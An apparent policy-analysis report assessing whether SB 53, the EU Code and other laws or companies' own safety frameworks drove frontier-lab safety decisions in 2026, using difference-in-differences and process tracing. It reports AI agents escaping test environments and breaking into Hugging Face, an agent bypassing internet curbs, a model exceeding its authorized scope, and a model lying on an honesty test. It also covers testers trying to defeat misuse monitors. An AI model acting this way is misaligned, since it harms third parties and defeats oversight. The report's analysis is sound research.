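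The Institute also gave reviewers, for the first time, the relevant provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as background. A reviewer who has just read what a statute requires may mark a company down for lacking it, so the laws could have lowered the grades even if no company behaved worse.

Comparing practice before and after a law can't show the law's effect without some estimate of what would have happened anyway. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that developers' transparency about their models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. If it would have kept declining in 2026 without the law, an unchanged score could hide a benefit.

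### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in something a law affected with the change in something it didn't affect. Suppose that, before a law takes effect, developers follow 50 percent of the practices it will require and 40 percent of similar practices it won't. A year later, they follow 80 percent and 45 percent. Adoption of the required practices rose by 30 percentage points and adoption of the others by 5, so the estimated effect of the law is 25 points.

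Subtracting the 5 points removes the effect of anything that raised both kinds of practice, such as better testing tools or public alarm about a new model. The estimate is right only if the required practices would also have risen by 5 points without the law, from 50 to 55. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. In the earlier notation, 55 is an estimate of today's Y(1,0), which nobody can observe, so nobody can check the assumption directly.

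Researchers usually check whether required and other practices moved together in the years before the law. If they did, it is more plausible that they would have kept doing so without it. For AI, though, the earlier years are ambiguous. For example, the required practices might already have risen from 40 to 50 in the year before the law, while the others stayed at 40.

| Share of practices followed | A year before the law | Just before the law | A year after |
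|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Not required | 40 | 40 | 45 |

The estimate depends on what caused that early rise of 10 points. If companies were responding to the law they expected, the rise is part of the law's effect, so the starting point should be 40 and the estimate is (80 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 35 points. If they were improving these practices for their own reasons, and the gap would have widened by another 10 points anyway, the estimate is 25 − 10 = 15 points.

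Dates can sometimes help to choose between them. A rise looks like anticipation if it began in the weeks after a bill appeared, but not if it began before anyone had proposed the rule. Since AI developers had expected regulation for years, it may often be best to report the whole range.

The law may also affect practices it doesn't require. Suppose both kinds of practice would have risen by 15 points without the law, but the law led companies to move staff from unrequired work to required work. Required practices reached 80 instead of 65, a gain of 15 points, and unrequired practices reached 45 instead of 55, a loss of 10. The estimate is still 25, but it now combines the gain in required practices with the loss in unrequired ones.

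### Companies that signed the Code against Meta

Meta refused to sign the EU Code, so it looks like a natural comparison for the companies that signed. In the index, the four signatories' scores fell by 0.16 on average, while Meta's rose by 0.22. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore −0.38. Read causally, this would mean that signing lowered a company's score by slightly more than the step from C+ to C. Without xAI, whose score fell by far the most among the signatories, the estimate is −0.26.

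That result is unpersuasive because companies decided in the summer of 2025 whether to sign, and both scores date from later. Any improvement that signatories made on signing is therefore already in the December figure. The July 2025 edition would be a better baseline.

The AI Act and SB 53 also bind Meta, even though it didn't sign the Code. Comparing Meta with the signatories can therefore show at most what signing adds for companies that already face legal duties. It can't show the effect of the laws as a whole, and Meta's better score could even be a result of those laws. Meta published a new framework in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, but it also released a new flagship model that month, so changes in its testing may be due to the model rather than the law.

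Meta, which refused to sign the Code, may also be copying the companies that signed. In its new framework, Meta promises to publish a description of how it intends its models to behave. Signatories have to include such a description in their reports to the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing theirs before the Code existed. If Meta adopts the signatories' practices, comparing it with them will understate the Code's effect.

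The comparison works better on a subject that the Code covers and SB 53 doesn't, such as harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta ran more internal and external evaluations than before but left out manipulation. If Meta and the signatories all test for cyberattacks over the next few years, but only the signatories regularly test for manipulation, signing the Code would be a fairly convincing explanation for the difference.

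Even then, the small number of companies limits what anyone could conclude. Suppose there are eight covered developers and one refused to sign. If signing makes no difference, and any of the eight was equally likely to be the refuser, the chance that the refuser has the worst record is 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent. This is the smallest one-sided permutation p-value the comparison could produce, however badly the refuser did. Researchers commonly look for 5 percent or less, which would take at least twenty companies if only one refused.

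The index covers only five American developers, and only Meta refused to sign, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 5. Meta's score improved more than any signatory's, so a test of whether refusing made a company worse gives a p-value of 1. The Haifa researchers had only ten day-care centres, but they fined six of them, so their smallest possible p-value was 1 in 210. For AI, a second refusal would help more than years of extra data about Meta, because with two refusers among eight companies the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 28, or 3.6 percent.

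The calculation also treats Meta's refusal as random, although Meta presumably refused for reasons that also affect how it handles safety.

### Which companies the laws cover

Comparing covered and uncovered developers requires sorting them correctly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. If that were right, SB 53 would have bound no developer when it took effect, and every change in practice in early 2026 would count as voluntary or as preparation.

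The claim is almost certainly wrong. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computing developers use to train their models, puts Grok 4 near 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold. Such estimates are rough, but Grok 4 would exceed the threshold even if this one were four times too high. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, more than two months before Governor Newsom signed the bill.

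Brookings also estimates that five to eight companies fall under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The estimate is plausible by itself, but it doesn't fit Brookings's claim about computing, because the law's revenue test matters only for companies that also meet the computing test.

Public compute estimates are least reliable for companies that say little about their training runs, so a company's own behaviour is sometimes better evidence of whether SB 53 covers it. Anthropic published a framework to comply with the law, and OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. Neither would have had much reason to do so if it thought it was exempt. Amazon and Nvidia clearly meet the revenue threshold, but it is harder to tell whether they meet the computing threshold. A careful study would report its results both with these companies counted as covered and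 with them counted as uncovered.

SaferAI's ratings of twelve companies give an idea of how much the covered and uncovered groups differed at the start. Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver probably fall outside SB 53's framework duty because their models are smaller. They averaged 13 percent, against 22 percent for the other eight. Changes in the two groups can still be compared, but the gap makes it harder to believe that they would have followed parallel trends without the law. A developer of small models has fewer dangerous abilities to test for, and it may add safeguards later because its models improve.

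G42 scored 24 percent, higher than six of the eight larger companies. SaferAI discloses in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it helped write G42's framework, so the high score may partly reflect familiarity with the criteria. In a group of only four companies, one such score can move the average a lot.

Comparing companies just below the $500 million revenue line with those just above it would avoid much of this difficulty, because firms with revenue of $490 million and $510 million should be alike in most other ways. This method, called regression discontinuity, needs many companies near the line, and frontier AI has at most one or two. Brookings also reports a concern that companies might deliberately stay below a threshold. The companies just under it would then be those most eager to avoid the law, so the comparison would no longer be fair.

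Foreign developers are another possible comparison group. In the index, the average score fell by 0.08 for the five American companies and by 0.30 for the three Chinese companies. This is a difference of +0.22 in favour of the laws, whereas the comparison with Meta gave −0.38. As in the accounting studies, the sign of the result depends on the choice of comparison group. The Chinese developers also face their own government's rules, and the AI Act applies to any developer that offers a large enough model in the EU, wherever it is based.

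Mistral, the French developer, comes closest to the missing case of a company with a legal duty and no policy of its own. It signed the entire EU Code and promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute found none and gave it the lowest score of nine companies. Mistral may have written one that only the AI Office can see. It would be valuable to know what Mistral does under the law alone, but for now the AI Office may be the only outsider able to find out.

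### Required and unrequired practices within one company

The strongest design available compares required and unrequired practices within the same company. In any given month, OpenAI's leaders, models and rivals are the same for both kinds of practice. If OpenAI becomes more cautious after a scandal, or more hurried after a competitor's release, the change should affect both. A comparison between OpenAI and Meta includes every difference between the two companies, and more data about either one would not remove those differences.

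Comparing required with unrequired practices within each company also makes better use of a small number of companies. If the law made no difference and each result were a coin toss, the chance that required practices would improve more in all five of five companies would be 1 in 32. If one refuser were instead compared with four other companies, the chance that the refuser would improve least would be 1 in 5. The true chance in the first case is somewhat higher than 1 in 32 because companies copy each other.

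The July 2026 index contains enough to try this informally.

| Practice | Legal position | What the index found by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | SB 53 requires it of large developers | Anthropic, Google and Meta had updated theirs in 2026 |
| Channel for employees to report dangers | SB 53 requires one | Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies; Google and Meta described theirs in a survey |
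| Covering risks from internal use of models | SB 53 requires the framework to address it | OpenAI's outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use |
| Independent evaluators | The Code requires them, with exceptions | Almost no company had truly independent review |
| Trials of how much a model helps people do harm | No law specifically requires them | No company ran one on its flagship model |
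| Promise to pause development alone | No law requires it | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened theirs |

The companies updated the documents the law requires and weakened a promise it doesn't require. A legal effect would produce this pattern, but competition would also weaken pause promises much more than publishing commitments even without a law, because pausing development sets a company back far more than publishing a document. Parallel trends therefore clearly fails for this pair, and the estimated effect of the law would include a difference caused by competition.

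The required practices in the middle of the table are less encouraging. The laws would have to change the work itself in outside testing and internal use, and reviewers still found serious gaps in both. A company may be able to satisfy SB 53 by describing its internal risks without changing the order in which it tests and uses a model.

A fair comparison needs two practices that cost about the same and involve the same staff. The Code's minimum requirements include testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but not whether it encourages users to harm themselves, which also falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Companies run both tests on a single model before release. However, families have sued several companies over suicides, which gives companies another strong reason to test for self-harm, so this comparison would probably understate the legal effect on cyber testing.

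Staff transfers remain a threat to this design because one safety team usually does both required and unrequired work. Moving staff to required work can weaken the unrequired practices and make the estimate too high. Studies using this design should report the unrequired practices separately, as well as the difference, so that any decline is visible. The estimate can also be too low if, for example, a company hires twenty people to comply with SB 53 and they improve the unrequired practices too.

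Legislators also often chose to require practices that leading companies already favoured and were already expanding, which can inflate an estimate of a law's effect, as the earlier table showed. Practices that nearly made it into a law are useful comparisons. For example, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to SB 53 and then removed it. That requirement had enough support to reach a late draft, and it resembles the duties that survived more closely than a practice nobody proposed would.

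A change in one company's practice after a law takes effect isn't enough to show that the law caused it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to publish a full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done, and by June 2026 Anthropic had published one. The change could be due to SB 53, which took effect in between and requires a reporting channel, but it could also be due to the Institute's advice or a wish to match OpenAI. SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish its full whistleblowing policy.

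The baseline studies could support a much better test than the index. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, before any of these duties applied, and published their rubric and the reasons for every score. A researcher could mark each of the 30 indicators as required or not under SB 53 and the Code, then score the same companies again on evidence up to the end of 2026. External testing and model weight security would count as required, and support for AI education as not required.

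SaferAI's 65 criteria could be used for the same exercise on the documents. SaferAI keeps its method fixed between editions, and the Future of Life Institute notes that it updated its ratings in July 2026. If the documents improved on required subjects but conduct didn't, the law would mainly have changed what companies write.

Both comparisons rely on what companies publish, and the laws increase how much they publish, so records kept by outsiders are more reliable. Evaluators such as METR could record when they got access to each model and how many days they had before its release. These records would show a change in conduct even if companies' documents stayed the same.

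### Dates that could serve as tests

Several dates change one part of the law while leaving the rest alone, which makes them more useful than the original start dates.

| Date | What changes | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can impose fines, but the duties stay the same | Duties that only the Code imposes, before and after |
| 1 January 2027 | New York requires more detail and faster incident reports | The wording on the ten shared topics and the speed of reports |
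| 1 January 2028 | Illinois begins to require annual audits | Companies that hired auditors earlier and those that waited |
| No fixed date | Congress or a court overrides state laws | Duties that only states impose and duties that the EU also imposes |

Comparing practice before and after the August 2026 enforcement date can help separate the effect of the written rule from the effect of the threat of enforcement. The accounting gains appeared only where enforcement was strong, so the comparison should focus on subjects that only the Code covers, such as manipulation testing. Companies knew the date well in advance, so some may have adjusted in the spring, when OpenAI published its legal framework.

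January 2027 is a weaker test because New York's law begins, parts of the Illinois law take effect, and SB 53's annual reviews of frameworks fall due around the same time. A company that publishes a more detailed framework that month could be responding to New York's law or just completing a scheduled review. Incident reports offer a clearer test, since New York's deadline is much shorter than California's for most incidents. If companies that used to report to California after ten days start reporting within three days, the New York law would be the obvious reason. Outsiders could only see this change if the two states published the delays, though, and California plans to publish only anonymised summaries.

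Companies can also enter SB 53's upper tier at the start of each year, because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year. A developer that has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations and first passes $500 million in revenue in 2026 must have a framework from January 2027. Its models and staff would be much the same in December and January, so a sudden change in its practice would be good evidence of a legal effect. However, the company would expect to cross the threshold and might write its framework early.

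The Illinois audits allow a comparison over a longer period. A company that has its first audit in 2026 probably isn't doing it only because of Illinois's requirement, but one that waits until January 2028 almost certainly is.

A federal override that removed the state duties without replacing them would be the most informative event. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still have to write frameworks for the EU, but no law would make them publish the full text, so whether they kept publishing would be a fairly direct test of a voluntary motive.

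The test would fail if Congress also passed its own disclosure rule, as it might under the White House's proposal for a light federal statute. It would also fail if a court struck down only California's law after New York's had taken effect, because the New York duties are nearly the same. If all the state laws were gone and nothing replaced them, OpenAI's choice would be easier to interpret. If it withdrew the Frontier Governance Framework but kept following the Preparedness Framework, its own policy would have outlasted the law. If it also cut back the testing that both documents describe, the law had probably been responsible for more of that testing than OpenAI's policy.

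## Company decisions in 2026 to which both a self-set policy and a law applied

The dates, costs and explanations of a decision about a single model can sometimes be evidence for one motive over another, even when there is no other company to compare with. In February 2026, OpenAI and Google each released a model, and critics of each release could cite both a company policy and a law. From July, OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed their work in ways that no law clearly required.

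### Reading motives from records

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to explain single events. The researcher works out which records each possible cause would have left, then looks for records that are likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.

Suppose an analyst thinks that a company's policy and the law are equally likely to have caused a delayed release, then finds an internal memo ordering the delay because the model crossed a threshold in the policy. If she would expect such a memo in 60 percent of cases where the policy was the cause and 10 percent of cases where the law was, the probability that the policy was the cause rises from 50 percent to 60 / (60 + 10) = 86 percent. A press release in which the company credits its policy is much weaker evidence, because companies like to present good conduct as their own choice. If she would expect one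 in 95 percent of the policy cases and 80 percent of the legal ones, the probability rises only to 54 percent.

Public evidence also tends to understate legal motives, because companies publish posts about their policies but keep confidential the legal advice that would best reveal those motives. A post that never mentions the law is therefore weak evidence that the law played no part.

Dates can provide more evidence, because a law or threshold that didn't yet apply can't explain a decision unless the company expected it. The calculation above also assumes only two possible causes, but in 2026 there were others, including accidents inside the companies, press coverage, investigators and customers.

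### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other long computing tasks, on 5 February 2026. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did this, but couldn't rule it out because the model had met the thresholds OpenAI set on all three of its hacking evaluations. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one. In simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80 percent of scenarios, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex.

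OpenAI's High rating is fairly good evidence that the policy affected conduct. SB 53 sets no threshold of its own, and since January a High rating could expose OpenAI to a penalty if it skipped the safeguards that rating requires. A company worried only about liability could have cited the lack of definitive evidence and rated the model lower. A High rating also advertises a coding model's skill, but OpenAI applied the same criteria to earlier models and didn't rate them High.

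Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rated High for cyber capability requires safeguards against misuse for outside release, and safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) for large-scale use inside the company. To prevent misuse, OpenAI built an automated monitor to catch dangerous requests, asked frequent users of risky hacking features to verify their identity, and had expert testers spend 3,526 hours trying to defeat the monitor.

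The Midas Project's complaint concerned misalignment. Nolan reported that the group claimed OpenAI didn't appear to have put the required safeguards in place before release. By its own account, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its models for five months, but not in real time, and it wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use.

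The argument was therefore about whether the framework required such safeguards. OpenAI said the framework required them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company called the wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this kind of autonomy.

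The phrase about autonomy appears in a table in the framework, in the column that describes the risk. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, includes protection against misalignment but doesn't mention autonomy. Elsewhere, the framework lists a model's lack of autonomous ability among the arguments that a safeguards report can include. On that reading, OpenAI could cite low autonomy to satisfy the requirement but still had to write the report. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such reports, had confirmed the lack of autonomy, so OpenAI may have made a similar assessment without writing the report. The critics' reading fits the text better, though the table is worded loosely enough to make OpenAI's reading possible.

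Other readers mostly sided with the critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is useful because it was written when the new text came out, before anyone had a stake in this dispute. It praised the framework for prominently covering misalignment during internal use but called its sections on safeguards too unspecific to amount to much of a commitment, and both judgements held up.

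It is also uncertain whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, an outside security company, gave it. However, testers from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make meaningful progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project said that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

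California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could have settled the question, but his office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. A week later Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The case he was pursuing at the time concerned sexualized images from xAI's chatbot. When Nolan returned to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute in July, OpenAI and its critics were still exchanging claims.

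### Whether the law changed the release or only the argument

OpenAI released the model on schedule, put a note about the wording in the safety report, and left its framework unchanged. If SB 53 had added force to OpenAI's policy, one would expect OpenAI to have applied the safeguards, delayed the release, or amended the framework before the release. Amending it would have been easy, because the law lets a company revise its framework if it publishes a justification.

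OpenAI published the note with the model, five days before Nolan's article, so it wasn't a response to press coverage. Somebody at OpenAI had evidently compared the release with the framework's text and found a mismatch. A legal review would make that comparison, and a company that expected a question from the Attorney General would want its intended meaning on file. But an ordinary internal check could have produced the same note, since the framework lets any employee raise a possible violation.

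Companies also argued about the scope of their promises before California could penalize them. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, Gallagher writes, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, saying the threshold didn't apply to coding models. EU duties had begun by then, but no regulator could yet enforce them. Companies are therefore only slightly more likely to argue over wording when they face a legal penalty than when they don't.

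The monitoring that OpenAI did have is also hard to credit to California. It dates from about September 2025, when SB 53 was awaiting the governor's signature or had just received it. OpenAI says the monitoring grew out of its work on detecting deception before GPT-5's release, which suggests the company's own research led to it, although OpenAI could also have been preparing for either law.

On this evidence, SB 53 made the dispute more serious but did not visibly change the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 basically requires only that a company choose a plan, follow it and be honest about it. The law may have had its effect later, in May, when OpenAI left the disputed safeguards out of its new legal document.

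### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February, a week after the GPT-5.3-Codex release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning about a problem. Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but it published none for this one.

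A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think was already running on this new model.

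If the suspicion is right, SB 53 is also relevant, because a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. Google's description of Deep Think as the old model would then have mattered under both the policy and the law. If Google did run the extra tests, it did roughly what its policy promised but kept the results private, so it fell short on disclosure, which the law addresses most directly. Neither the policy nor the law led Google to publish an evaluation on the day of release. The week's delay is too short to show much more, since Google may have timed the documentation for the larger launch.

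### Slowing down without a legal order

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts within days.

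OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed parts of their work. Anthropic gives its account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The source for the last decision in the table is Reuters (September 2026), *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

| Decision | Company policy | Legal document | What the company did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
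| OpenAI pauses training, by August | Requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level | Covers internal use only in some cases | Stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August | The July incident and early evidence about Astra |
| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra, August to September | Halt development until there are standards for the Critical level | Top cyber tier in nearly the same words, with no halt | Paused work that fell short of new controls, delayed release, limited access to hacking features | Astra might be, and then was, Critical |
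| Anthropic pauses some training, August | No cyber threshold, and no promise to pause alone since February | Cyber tiers and a general process for adding safeguards | Stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks | Better alignment and security |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Sufficient safeguards before release | No release if the remaining risk is too high | Dropped a planned October release | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope |

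### The two-week training pause

OpenAI's own policy is unlikely to have caused the company's first training pause, because the pause began before OpenAI had applied the policy's Critical threshold to Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. The company described the pause as finished, so it must have started by 4 August. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided only on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra.

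OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, also links the pause to the July incident. OpenAI says it used the pause to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. Accidents had also caused a smaller pause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company had suspended internal access to a long-running model after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

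Some critics thought the policy should have applied earlier. Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) that the agents in the July incident appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about this. Johnston conceded that the definition requires attacks "of all severity levels", which the incident may not have shown. In August OpenAI said that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. Its August and September posts give no rating for the other, an unreleased model. If that model met the definition, the policy failed to halt development when it should have, and the later pause owed more to the incident than to the policy.

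### The Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

The policy's effect is clearer in how OpenAI treated Astra. By then, OpenAI already required its new monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the finding about Astra, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Astra had played no part in the July incident. If the incident alone had prompted this extra rule, the rule would probably have covered the models that had escaped. Its date and scope both match the threshold.

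This is the best single piece of evidence from 2026 that a company's policy led it to do something no law clearly required, but it isn't conclusive. Staff who had just dealt with a serious break-in might have put extra controls on their model most capable of hacking even without the policy.

OpenAI followed the framework only in part. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suitable for a Critical model. OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that didn't meet its new controls. That is defensible if the controls it announced on 7 August count as the missing standards, but then OpenAI was judging whether it had met a condition it wrote itself.

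In the framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewrite was still under way on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing definition and, in the same post, judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

The law explains the slower development less well. OpenAI's legal document lets a model continue in development if the remaining risk is acceptable, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. SB 53 does require a framework to address internal use. But on 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the Act to models still in training and evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, which suggests it did not think the Act already required this.

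The request is weaker evidence of public spirit. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and an amended law would place a similar burden on competitors. The Next Web quotes a Google DeepMind employee who doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

The motives for the release decision overlap, because both of OpenAI's documents and the EU Code rule out releasing a model whose risks remain too high. The AI Office had gained its power to fine companies on 2 August, five days before OpenAI's announcement about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's posts don't mention the AI Office. Companies prefer to credit their own policies, so this omission is very weak evidence that the law had no influence.

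### Anthropic's pause as a comparison

Anthropic's pause makes it harder to credit OpenAI's policy with OpenAI's training pauses in July and August. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and the company had already dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It still stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after similar accidents. If a company without the promise behaved much like one with it, the promise probably wasn't necessary for the pauses.

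The comparison is inexact because Anthropic did have a policy covering sabotage by its own models, and the two pauses may have differed a lot in size. Neither company has published figures that would allow a comparison. OpenAI says only that its security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI paused again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got around a restriction on internet access. OpenAI responded by halting all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. This was closer to the halt described in the framework than anything OpenAI did in August. But OpenAI had continued working after rating Astra Critical three weeks earlier, and the change on 20 September was in an agent's behaviour, so an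 accident is again the better explanation for the timing.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October is the hardest to attribute to one motive. Its policy requires it to show that a Critical model is safe against both malicious users and the model's own misbehaviour, and a model that doesn't stay within its authorized scope would not meet the second requirement. The legal document would also forbid release if OpenAI judged the remaining risk too high. OpenAI may have had a commercial motive too, since business customers have reason not to want an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

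The written record is also thin, since the public account comes from a newspaper report about internal tests. Knowing the order of events inside OpenAI would help identify the cause. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release when the test results arrived, the policy's own procedure contributed to the decision. If executives shelved the model after the late-September pause and the group approved that decision afterwards, outside pressure or the accident is the more likely cause. All of these motives favoured withholding the model, so more than one may well have been sufficient on its own.

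### How far other motives weaken the credit

| Date in 2026 | Outside pressure | Company decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| 12 June | OpenAI confirms that it is cooperating with a multistate investigation | |
| 25 July | Experts say that OpenAI may have passed its own limit | |
| 4 August | State attorneys general write to OpenAI about the July incident | Latest date for the start of the two-week pause |
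| 7 August | | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 1 September | | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| Early September | Reports of investigations by California and a US senator | |
| 28 September | | Report that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 September | A federal official confirms an industry-wide investigation | |

A coalition of state attorneys general had already requested information from OpenAI on a wide range of topics before the July incident (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). After the incident, a coalition of 15 states, including Iowa and Pennsylvania, accused OpenAI in a letter of failing to confirm that its test environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026; Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The letter came too late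 to explain the start of the two-week pause, but it could have affected how openly OpenAI discussed Astra three days later.

Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, explain less about August. Axios reported Senator Josh Hawley's investigation in September, in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, after OpenAI had rated Astra. Reuters confirmed the FTC's investigation on 30 September, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, but Axios reports in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that it began before OpenAI disclosed the July incident. If the companies knew about the FTC investigation privately, it could have influenced both of their summer pauses. Both investigations were public or nearly so when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the case for crediting its policy is much weaker there than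 for August.

Liability is a legal motive largely unrelated to safety frameworks. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, but developers can be sued under other laws. The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. After a break-in at another company, lawyers would have recommended tighter controls even if neither SB 53 nor the Preparedness Framework existed.

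OpenAI also has a binding agreement with California from its 2025 corporate restructuring. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an article in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks relaying Politico, reports that the agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The April 2025 framework had already given a board committee oversight of release decisions. A step that looks purely voluntary, such as sending a release decision to that committee, may therefore now have a legal basis outside both SB 53 and the AI Act.

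Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers' convenience alone would have favored looser safeguards, but customers also need to trust an agent with their systems, so strict controls could help sales in the long run. The Next Web reports a more cynical reading by Business Insider's Pranav Dixit, in which OpenAI tells the public that its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down.

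These motives explain why OpenAI felt it had to act in August. They explain less well why it set special rules for Astra the day after a threshold finding, or why it used a definition from its 2025 policy to decide which model needed them. The policy partly explains the form of the response and the choice of model, but much less of the decision to respond.

### Records that could settle more of this

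SB 53 and the EU Code make companies record some of what an outsider would need to know, but the most useful records mostly go to officials.

| Record | Who can read it | What it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal risk assessments, normally every three months (SB 53) | California's Office of Emergency Services | What OpenAI told the state about GPT-5.3-Codex or Astra before release |
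| Model reports (EU Code) | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | Why the company accepted a model's remaining risk, and when |
| Reports published with new models (SB 53) | Everyone | The reasons a company chose to make public |
| Written decisions of the Safety Advisory Group (company policy) | OpenAI, whose employees can ask for a summary | Whether the policy's procedure came before or after the decision |
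| Audit reports (Illinois, from 2028) | The auditor and the state, with a redacted version for the public | Whether a company followed its legal document |

For GPT-5.3-Codex, the summaries sent to California matter most because they cover catastrophic risk from a company's use of its own models, which was the subject of the dispute. If a summary from before 5 February discussed the missing safeguards, the law had at least made someone examine the problem before release. If the first mention came after the Midas Project's complaint, the complaint probably prompted it. But a company has to summarize only the assessments it has made, so there may be no relevant summary.

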